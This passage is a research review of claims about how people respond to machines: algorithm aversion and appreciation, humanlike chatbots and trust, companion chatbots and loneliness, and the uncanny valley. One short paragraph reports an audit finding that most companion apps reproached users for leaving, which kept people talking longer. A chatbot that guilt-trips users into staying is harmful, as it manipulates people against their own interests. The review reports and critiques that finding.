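Simmons and Nelson noticed a problem in the original survey while preparing the replications. Only participants who saw the humanlike laptops read that they "won't regret choosing" Belio, the laptop with more stars. This sales pitch could explain any extra preference for Belio in that group, even if the humanlike design didn't change how participants compared the laptops.

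Simmons and Nelson doubted that the sentence mattered much, but kept it so that their studies would match the original. If they had found a large effect, they couldn't have told whether human-likeness or the sentence caused it. Because the sentence should have pushed people towards Belio, the small effects they found are stronger evidence against the claim than they would have been without it.

The instruction to treat each laptop as a person creates a less obvious problem, because it asks people to consider the laptops one at a time, as wholes, which is how human-likeness is supposed to make them judge. The other group was told only to process the information. A fairer comparison group would consider each laptop as a whole without imagining a person. The instruction and the first-person descriptions also made the laptops seem only modestly more human (2.79 out of 9, against 1.31 for the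 ordinary ones), so most participants were probably playing along without really seeing the laptops as people.

Huang and colleagues were aware that humanlike designs can also change other things, such as attractiveness. Adding eyes and limbs to pictures of cameras made them less attractive (4.99 out of 9, against 6.13), while snack packets with faces were more attractive than the same packets with the faces edited out (6.50 against 5.38). The researchers argue that attractiveness cannot explain their results, because it moved in opposite directions while the effect on judgement stayed the same. This is a good argument against attractiveness as the only explanation, but a different side effect could still explain the result of each experiment, such as the instruction in one and an oddly blank snack packet in another.

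In a later, cleaner experiment, researchers changed only the round parts of two stereo speakers so that they did or did not resemble eyes, and the two designs did not differ significantly in how attractive, cute or fun people found them. Other experiments directly measured how people compared products. When 67 students compared restaurants and 91 compared cameras, those who saw the humanlike versions moved the mouse or their eyes more within one option and less between the two. The evidence was fairly strong for the restaurants (*p* = 0.006) but only just significant for the cameras (*p* = 0.048), and both samples were small, so both results need retesting. The general claim that human features change how people compare products has not yet been properly tested.

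Simmons and Nelson could find the extra sentence because Huang and colleagues shared the whole survey. The article mentions first-person language but gives no reason to suspect that only one group read a recommendation. Anyone who rebuilt the experiment from the article would probably have left the sentence out, and if the effect had then vanished, they could not have known whether the omission was why. The replicators of the 2008 gadget study did not have its average ratings, so they could not tell whether people had stopped seeing anything human in Clocky or had hardly done so in the first place.

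## Do people distrust advice because a machine gives it?

Algorithm aversion is the claim that people are generally reluctant to use algorithms, even when the algorithms have no face, voice or personality. In most of this research, an algorithm is a formula that turns information into a forecast, such as how well an applicant will do on a course. Formulas usually forecast better than people, so this reluctance would lead to worse forecasts.

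Two well-known articles seem to disagree about whether people distrust advice from algorithms, but the two teams asked different questions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied whether people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and reported that people often choose a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied how people treat an algorithm's advice before they have seen how accurate it is, and reported that people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm.

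### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They predicted each real past applicant's percentile among classmates from details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

1. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate these were. A third did both, and a control group skipped this stage.
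2. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would set their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

A later experiment with 1,036 online workers used the same four groups but a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, reproduced the published results and give the number of people who made each choice:

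| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model (admissions) | Chose the model (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Most participants who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, so the experiments don't show a general dislike of algorithms. Seeing its forecasts lowered the share of participants who chose it by 40 percentage points in the first task and by about 15 in the second. Seeing their own errors made no clear difference to participants' choices. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

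The admissions model was not very good. Guessing the 50th percentile for every applicant would give an average error of about 25 percentiles, while the model's average error was 23 and the participants' was 27. People who watched the model therefore had good reason to think less of it, but they were wrong to keep trusting their own forecasts. The airline model was much better, with an average error of 4.4 ranks compared with 8.3 for the participants. That may be why fewer people abandoned it, although the two experiments also differed in setting and pay.

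It is also unclear whether people learned more from the model's errors than from their own. In the airline experiment, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had watched only the model expected 15. People's estimates of their own performance also fell by about half, from 17 in the control group to 8 among those who had seen only their own forecasts. On a five-point confidence scale, though, only confidence in the model clearly fell.

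People's overconfidence in their own forecasts cannot explain the whole effect. In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant, and those who had seen the model's forecasts were again less likely to choose it.

The airline experiment directly replicated an earlier one with 410 people. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it to check that the finding was not due to chance, because some similar studies had given weaker results. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 8 to 21 percentage points, so the effect is well established for this task, though a repeat by another team would still be valuable.

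*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people, in which participants judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than identical human mistakes. This depended on whether the researchers presented the human or the algorithm as the conventional choice. Expectations about learning may matter too. Participants in the 2015 experiments thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes.

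The claim that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err has held up. The size of the drop varies greatly, and some of it can be a sensible response to a mediocre algorithm.

### Weight on advice

In most of their tests, Logg and colleagues measured how closely people followed advice instead of asking them to choose between forecasters. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, the average guess from an earlier study. Half read that it was an average of other participants' estimates, and the other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates.

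The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds, reads advice that says 163 and changes the guess to 152. The weight on advice is (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 9/20, or 0.45. Someone who moved only to 149 would score 0.30. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. The researchers counted negative scores as 0 and scores above 1 as 1.

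The measure is crude when the first guess is close to the advice. A person who moves from 161 to 163 scores 1 after changing the guess by two pounds. This adds noise, but it shouldn't favour either label, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

| Task | People | Weight on an algorithm's advice | Weight on other people's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
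| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Whether one person would be attracted to another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A person's weight, with students | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The first difference has an effect size of *d* = 0.42. Logg and colleagues preregistered the other three tests, and they also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice, which shows how widely experts had accepted algorithm aversion as a general rule.

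These results are limited because the human advisers were other ordinary participants, not doctors or professional forecasters. In the fourth test, the human advice came from a single participant, and it is reasonable to expect a calculation to be more accurate than one stranger's guess.

People can also give an algorithm more weight than a person and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, the algorithm's advice combined 314 estimates, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. For the most accurate answers, participants should have adopted the algorithm's estimate almost completely and moved halfway towards the person's. They actually gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24, so they undervalued the algorithm's advice by more. That shortfall could be read as algorithm aversion, although participants showed appreciation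 in giving more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm.

### Replications of the initial preference

Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task from 2015, but only the condition in which people know nothing about anyone's accuracy. Half of the 403 people chose between the algorithm and another participant, and 88% picked the algorithm. The other half chose between the algorithm and themselves, and 66% picked the algorithm. This supports the earlier finding that people start out willing to use an algorithm. It also shows that some apparent distrust of algorithms is a preference for one's own judgement, which would make people less willing to rely on a human adviser too.

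*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* also found that people relied more on algorithms than on other people, especially on harder tasks. It was a conceptual replication with three preregistered experiments and 1,500 people. But the 70 national security professionals tested by Logg and colleagues gave little weight to advice from either source. With the algorithm's advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

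The narrower claim of algorithm appreciation has held up. Ordinary people give numerical advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from other ordinary people. This doesn't show that they would prefer an algorithm to an expert.

### What changes the direction of the effect

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to reconcile the two findings, a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people. Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human *and* the decision does not call for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan (2025), people readily turn to AI to forecast share prices but often want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer.

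When both conditions were met, the average effect was a *d* of 0.27 in favour of AI. Otherwise, it was 0.50 in favour of humans. The supplement breaks the results down further. This table leaves out eight outliers, and positive numbers mean a preference for AI:

| Is AI seen as more capable? | Is personal treatment needed? | Samples | Average *d* | Range expected for 80% of similar studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
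| Yes | No | 46 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 14 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | 53 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | 35 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The bottom two rows are weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because preferring the adviser you think is better is not a bias against machines. The second row matters more because people in those studies preferred a human even though AI seemed more capable, and the range suggests they did so fairly consistently. But there are only 14 samples, and people may have thought that AI was more capable in general but would overlook something about their own case. If so, they were still choosing the adviser they expected to serve them better.

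The two conditions also leave much unexplained. The range in the first row includes negative values, so some studies should find a preference for humans even where the theory predicts the opposite. The studies being compared also differed in many other ways, and the theory was designed to explain conflicting results that already existed. However, Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept only the better-quality studies. When they also sorted decisions by how analytical or emotional they were, perceived capability still made a large difference, while emotion made little.

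In a second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), the average across 440 effects from 76,142 people was *d* = 0.21 against AI. The effect varied with what researchers called the machine, the kind of decision, the date and the research method. Because the average is so small and the effect varies so much, the average is little help in predicting how people will react in a particular case.

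Researchers also disagree about what counts as aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably better, while others include any disapproval of algorithms. The difference matters in medicine. Longoni and colleagues claimed in 2019 that people always prefer a human medical provider to an AI one. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and found that this was true only when the two had equally good records. People had some bias against the AI, but they clearly preferred it when they knew it performed better.

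The claim that people distrust advice because a machine gives it has held up only in a narrower form. People tend to prefer a human adviser when they want someone to consider their individual case or, at least in medicine, when the human and the machine seem equally good. In other situations they are often willing to follow an algorithm, and sometimes prefer one.

### From forecasting formulas to current AI

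The newest articles that Qin and colleagues list are from 2022, so their meta-analysis contains almost no direct evidence on chatbots built on large language models. Most of the machines in it were forecasting formulas, recommendation systems, robots or imaginary AI products.

Current AI systems differ from the 2015 admissions model in ways that could raise or lower trust. They can explain their advice and answer objections, whereas the admissions model gave only a number. They can also take personal details into account, which might weaken the preference for a human in personal decisions. But regular users have seen them make mistakes, unlike Logg and colleagues' participants, who knew nothing about the algorithm's record. Unlike the 2015 participants, though, users seldom learn the true answer right after each piece of advice, so they may miss many of the errors. A chatbot's humanlike manner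 may also affect trust, regardless of what people think of algorithms.

Recent experiments give little support to the idea that people reject machine advice by default. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, ran three experiments with 841 people. In the first, 211 people imagined investing part of their income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. The researchers varied the expected return (3% or 21%) and whether the participant kept the final say. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average was 3.75, which did not differ significantly from the midpoint of 4. The largest preference for the human within the 95% confidence interval was about a quarter of a standard deviation. No real money was at stake, so the experiment measured stated preference, not reliance.

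*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This task is closer to how people use a chatbot, but rating an answer is still different from acting on it.

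*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which people took longer to accept an algorithm's advice than a human's, but agreed with both about equally often. The researchers interpret the delay as aversion, because people seemed to need more evidence before deciding. The similar agreement rates matter more for predicting whether people will follow a machine's advice.

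People's stated views of AI can also differ from their behaviour, and not always in the same direction. Schaap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people sometimes said they preferred human advice, but this did not predict whether they used it. By contrast, *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and Feng, 2026) found that, across 46 experiments, people's opinions of AI services were neutral but their choices favoured humans. A hotel guest may think an AI receptionist is competent and still want to talk to a person, so a preference for human service need not mean distrust of a machine's advice.

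Predicting reliance on current AI from attitude surveys is risky, but most of the evidence is not about behaviour. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, a summary of the data behind the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, only 30% of the effects were measures of behaviour. Researchers have not yet properly tested whether people who have used an AI system for months, and know that it is often right, still abandon it after seeing it err. In the 2015 experiments, people saw at most 15 forecasts from an unfamiliar model, then made a single choice between using it every time and not at all. Someone using a chatbot, by contrast, can check one answer, ignore the next and come back an hour later with a different question.

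## Do humanlike chatbots win more trust and attachment?

Developers can make a chatbot's manner more humanlike with a few lines of instructions, such as giving it a name, having it use emojis or having it ask how the user's day went. People commonly believe that a humanlike manner makes users trust a chatbot more, and that a chatbot can be uncanny even without a face. There are also two opposite beliefs about companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance instead of help with tasks. Some people believe they relieve loneliness, and others believe they deepen it. Most of the good experiments date from 2025 and 2026, though nearly all of them used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

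### Seeming human and being trusted

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. People most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul.

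The team then built such features into an experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and they chatted with it for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied two sets of features separately:

- *Design:* a human name and icon, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length.
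- *Sociability:* warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adaptation to the user's style.

Participants then played the same kind of investment game as in the 2016 study of robot faces. In this version, they had 100 points worth real money, and a chatbot decided how much to return.

| Outcome | Most humanlike version compared with the least humanlike |
|---|---|
| Rated human-likeness, from 1 to 5 | 0.39 points higher (*d* of about 0.32) |
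| Number of messages people sent | higher (*d* = 0.25) |
| Rated competence and intelligence | no significant difference |
| Points entrusted to the chatbot | no difference (*d* = 0.002) |

The 95% confidence interval for trust is about −0.11 to 0.12, so this change in style is very unlikely to have a large effect. A small effect is still possible, because the change made the chatbot seem only modestly more human. If making a chatbot seem one standard deviation more human raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, this experiment should have produced a *d* of about 0.1, which is inside the interval.

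The game also measures trust that a selfish partner will be generous, because participants read that the chatbot was meant to maximise its own points. Someone could refuse to send it money and still believe what it says about cooking. However, the humanlike versions did not significantly raise trust on the questionnaire either.

The sociable versions asked follow-up questions, which people usually answer, and wrote more themselves. This helps explain the increase in messages. Because the chats had a fixed length, the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people wanted to keep talking.

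Schimmelpfennig and colleagues put more emphasis on differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in some humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of them. But each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect a *d* of about 0.4. The team also made 108 comparisons (three versions against the plainest one, on six outcomes in six countries), and about five would be significant by chance alone. The researchers rightly call these results exploratory, but their conclusion that the effects depend on culture needs a new test. They wrote an analysis plan in advance but never registered it because of an upload error.

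### Few studies measure what people do

The belief that human-likeness creates trust comes largely from questionnaires. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley. In 46, researchers only asked people about trust or related opinions and intentions. The other seven also recorded behaviour, but five used pictures or hypothetical situations, and the remaining two measured how competent people thought a robot was. No study measured trust through behaviour during a live encounter, and only two were about chatbots.

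Of the 41 studies that tested the link between uncanniness and trust, 17 reported a direct effect and ten reported no effect. These counts are a rough guide at best, because Alipour and colleagues accepted each article's own interpretation. They describe the 2016 investment game with robot faces as perhaps the strongest evidence. They also report that its dip in trust did not depend on the robots' expressions, but the dip disappeared among the less expressive faces.

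Alipour and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people said they trusted a more humanlike adviser more, but how far they followed its advice depended on how good the advice was.

### Friendly wording and wrong answers

Two experiments by a Dutch team tested whether people act on what a friendly chatbot tells them. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people in Britain decide whether an imaginary city should approve a budget for flood risks. Participants read an expert group's recommendation and then talked to a chatbot that argued against it. Every version of the chatbot used the same arguments, but the warm ones added praise, greetings and emojis. Some versions also explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies.

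Warmth made no detectable difference to trust or decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds, but only about 290 people had first approved it, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Without the personal explanations, warmth made the chatbot *less* persuasive, weakening its effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale (*p* = 0.031). With the explanations, the warm chatbot was about as persuasive as the plain one. Because the *p*-value is close to the significance threshold, the finding that warmth reduced persuasion needs to be replicated before anyone advises companies to remove warm touches such as emojis.

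The other experiment seems to support the worry about misplaced trust. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could check its answers online. The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to agree with the warm version than with the neutral one (*p* = 0.030).

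The estimated effect is fairly large, a doubling of the odds of agreeing, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%. But the confidence interval runs from almost no change to nearly four times the odds. The effect was about the same size when the chatbot was right, though not quite significant (*p* = 0.057). So warmth may make people somewhat more likely to agree in general, and there is no sign that it especially makes them accept errors. Across all the answers, the difference in agreement was not significant (*p* = 0.077), and people who used the warm chatbot were not significantly less accurate.

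Some humanlike behaviour may reduce trust. In an American sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that women liked and trusted chatbots less, and rated them as less humanlike, when the chatbots behaved like companions, for example by making claims about their relationship with the user. The effects were small. Men showed no significant effects, but establishing a difference between women and men would require testing it directly.

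The belief that a humanlike manner raises trust has not held up for short, everyday text conversations. Nobody has directly replicated the six-country experiment, but a separate team in another setting also found no detectable effect on stated trust. Researchers have not yet properly tested the belief for voice assistants, or for situations such as a medical scare, where people may have more reason to want a sympathetic adviser.

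### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Attachment takes longer than a five-minute chat to develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial was preregistered, and 89% of participants completed it.

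The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. A multiplier of −1 produced a cold, formal chatbot, 0 left the model unchanged, and +1 produced one that eagerly sought a relationship and might claim to have had human experiences. In the table, "friendly" means versions above 0 and "cold" means versions below 0. All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

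| Outcome | Friendly versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Reliance on it | 2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |

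Friendliness changed how people saw the chatbot much more than how much they said they relied on it. Its advantage also shrank over time, as the novelty explanation predicts, though partly because people came to like the cold versions more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

Kirk and colleagues also let people choose to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end, and 44% of those who finished the month did. This is a better measure of attachment than a questionnaire, but the result was less clear. The goodbye rate was highest for a moderately friendly chatbot but also fairly high for the coldest one, and the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Some people may have said goodbye out of habit.

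The claim that a friendlier manner increases attachment held up in this one large trial, mainly for what people said they felt. No other team has repeated the trial yet. Surveys of existing users have produced more dramatic results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes one in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except family members. But these people had chosen the app and kept using it, so their answers don't show how attached an average person would become.

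People can also keep using a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with affection. De Freitas describes an audit in which most companion apps put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave, for example by reproaching them for neglect. In an experiment with members of the general public, such messages kept people talking longer. A company that counts minutes of use could therefore mistake the effect of guilt for affection.

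### When a chatbot seems to have feelings

In 2017, Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler proposed an "uncanny valley of mind", in which a machine unsettles people by seeming to have emotions or understand theirs, whatever it looks like. The idea resembles Gray and Wegner's explanation for unease about robots, but it also applies to machines without bodies.

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler showed 92 people a virtual-reality scene in which two characters had an emotional and sympathetic conversation. They told some participants that people controlled the characters and others that a computer did. They also varied whether participants were told that the characters were following a script or acting on their own. People found the scene eeriest when they thought the characters were independent artificial intelligences. Since everyone saw the same scene, the characters'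 appearance cannot explain the difference.

The experiment had about 23 people in each of its four groups, so it could reliably detect only large effects. Participants also watched two machines talk to each other rather than talking to one themselves. A sympathetic AI was an unfamiliar idea in 2017, but many people have since used one.

Tests with language models give little support for an uncanny valley so far, mainly because they measured something else. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024) had people read online discussions, pick out the replies they thought bots had written, and say how comfortable they felt while reading. Participants identified the true source only 42% of the time. The researchers report an uncanny valley effect, but participants may have felt uncomfortable because they suspected a bot had written the reply. The study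 would have needed replies ranging from plainly mechanical to fully human to show a valley.

Kirk and colleagues also compare one of their results to the uncanny valley. People liked moderately friendly chatbots best and reacted less well to the friendliest version. However, the team measured liking and engagement, not eeriness, and these did not recover at the far end of the scale. A human stranger who behaved like a devoted friend in the first conversation might be off-putting too. The friendly versions also made AI seem more conscious, by 11 points out of 100, yet people liked them better on average than the cold ones. If apparent feelings were unsettling in themselves, people would more likely have preferred the cold versions.

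The uncanny valley of mind has not yet been properly tested with current chatbots. An experiment could have a chatbot give the same advice while varying how it talks about feelings, from not mentioning them to frequently claiming to have them, and measure eeriness separately from liking. Some participants would need to believe that a person wrote the messages, to check whether the same words would be unsettling from a human.

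### Replies labelled as AI

Researchers have used a similar design to study empathy, keeping the words identical and changing the supposed author. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and receive a reply. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI.

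Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same penalty in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Across nine studies, 6,282 people rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The finding has therefore held up across separate teams, unlike most claims about chatbots.

Despite this penalty, people sometimes rate AI replies above human ones. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that people rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written them. Good wording can evidently outweigh the label. But these raters were judging replies to other people's problems, and someone in distress may care more about whether anyone is really listening.

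### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The best-known evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after a 15-minute activity. The team recruited 601 people but excluded about half, mostly for misreading a question about the survey. Including those people led to the same conclusions.

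| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The drop in loneliness for the AI chatbot is a *d* of 0.25. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot worked as well as a person and better than YouTube. The first conclusion is uncertain because the groups were small. The second makes the common mistake of inferring that two drops differ because one was significant (the chatbot's) and the other just short of significant (YouTube's, *p* = 0.064). The chatbot's drop was 3.7 points larger, but the published *t* values imply a standard error of about 2.4 for that difference, so it is not significant (*p* of about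 0.12). The chatbot's advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, partly because sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier.

People who believed the chatbot was human also became less lonely, and their drop in loneliness did not differ significantly from that of people whose chatbot was openly artificial. This is weak evidence about labels, because only 37% of the people in the deception group believed the chatbot was human, and the researchers left out the rest.

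In a second, week-long experiment, 314 people completed daily conversations with a chatbot and 362 completed only a survey. The chatbot group felt less lonely after their conversations, but De Freitas notes in his 2026 review that the relief did not build up from day to day. The chatbot sessions took about 20 minutes and the survey took under two, so the comparison cannot show whether the chatbot helped more than any other pleasant daily activity would have. More people also dropped out of the chatbot group (23% compared with 14%).

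### Why longer studies reach other conclusions

Longer trials with more demanding comparisons have mostly found that chatbots bring no lasting relief from loneliness. The preregistered experiment in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI or write one sentence in a journal each day. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted a fellow student were less lonely after two weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared 21 days of Replika with 21 days of word games and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

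*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 participants by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The trial compared a text chatbot with two kinds of voice chatbot, and personal conversations with other kinds of conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives the preregistered outcomes, which included loneliness, measured from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence, measured from 1 to 5.

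| Study | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | before and after; other activities | lower straight after the chat |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | a short daily survey | lower, but with no build-up |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 2 weeks | texting a student; a one-sentence journal | no better than the journal |
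| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | word games | no significant effect |
| *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* | 4 weeks | other chatbots | very slightly lower in all groups |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | colder chatbots | no effect on a combined score for loneliness and social contact |

These results are compatible if a conversation lifts people's mood for only a few hours. Researchers would then find a benefit when they measured loneliness straight after a chat, but might not find one at the end of a month. Ruo-Ning Li, the two-week study's lead author, told 404 Media that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that friendly chatbots improved mood more than cold ones did, but the benefit shrank over the month and had no detectable effect on mental health.

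The choice of comparison matters as much as the timing. Almost anything beats sitting alone, whereas a word game, like a chatbot, gives people something to do each day. De Freitas's review cites a six-week trial he co-authored, in which a chatbot designed for wellbeing reduced students' loneliness compared with no intervention. He also objects that the students who texted each other in the two-week study had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both points could explain why the human partners did better, but neither shows that the chatbot was better than a journal.

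A small lasting benefit is still possible. With about 100 people per group, the two-week and three-week trials could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.4 or larger. Kirk and colleagues' estimate of 0.04 (interval −0.02 to 0.10) is far more precise, but everyone in that comparison used a chatbot.

The evidence that chatbots *deepen* loneliness is weaker. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people became slightly less lonely, socialised slightly less and grew more dependent on the chatbot. The changes in loneliness and socialising were tiny (coefficients of −0.02), and because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the researchers could not separate them from the effects of holidays or the season. The alarming headlines came mainly from the finding that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier. The researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use, so lonely people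 may have talked to it more. The psychologist Dunigan Folk found over 12 months that chatbot use and loneliness each predicted the other, but warned 404 Media against calling this a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could cause both.

In *Can we be friends with Mitsuku?*, Croes and Antheunis (2021) had people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku regularly for three weeks and found that they felt less close to it over time. This decline does not prove that chatbots do harm. The study also had no control group, and Mitsuku was much less capable than today's chatbots.

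The claim that companion chatbots relieve loneliness has therefore held up only for the period soon after a conversation. Separate teams have not found a lasting benefit over other activities, and the opposite claim, that chatbots make people lonelier, has not yet been properly tested. Most of these trials recruited people who had not sought a companion. De Freitas cites a survey in which 90% of student Replika users were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students, and 3% of the users said unprompted that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. A trial of average volunteers can easily miss a chatbot's effects on people like these, whether it helps them or keeps them from seeking better help.

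## How the claims were accepted before they were tested

Researchers started testing the uncanny valley more than 30 years after Mori proposed it, and the claim that people are polite to computers went almost as long without a direct replication. The belief that Japanese people are unusually fond of robots was in print by 1983, about two decades before surveys cast doubt on it. Publication dates, translations and citation counts document how these ideas spread, but the reasons people believed them mostly have to be inferred.

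### Three decades of little attention

Mori wrote his essay on the uncanny valley at an editor's request. He told Kageki (2012), in the interview *An Uncanny Mind*, that the magazine *Energy*, published by Esso's Japanese subsidiary, was preparing an issue on robotics and thought. He had found wax figures creepy since childhood, and new electronic prosthetic hands gave him the same feeling. He called the valley "my intuition" and said that the essay got no response.

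Robertson (2020), in *No Place for Robots*, counted English-language entries for "uncanny valley" on Google Scholar:

| Period | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 32 |
| 1980–1990 | 23 |
| 1990–2000 | 40 |
| 2000–2010 | 1,400 |
| 2010–2020 | over 11,100 |

The early figures are probably too high. According to Wordorigins.org's *uncanny valley* (2026), the phrase first appeared in English in 1978, in Jasia Reichardt's book *Robots: Fact, Fiction, and Prediction*, and only a handful of uses followed before 2001. Google Scholar also contains duplicates and keeps adding old papers. When Bartneck and colleagues searched it in August 2008, they found 364 entries in total. But these errors can't explain a 35-fold jump between the 1990s and the 2000s, and academic publishing grew far more slowly than that.

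Mori dated the change to a robotics conference in December 2005, which held a workshop on the uncanny valley. An English translation of the whole essay appeared the same year.

### Familiarity, affinity or likeability

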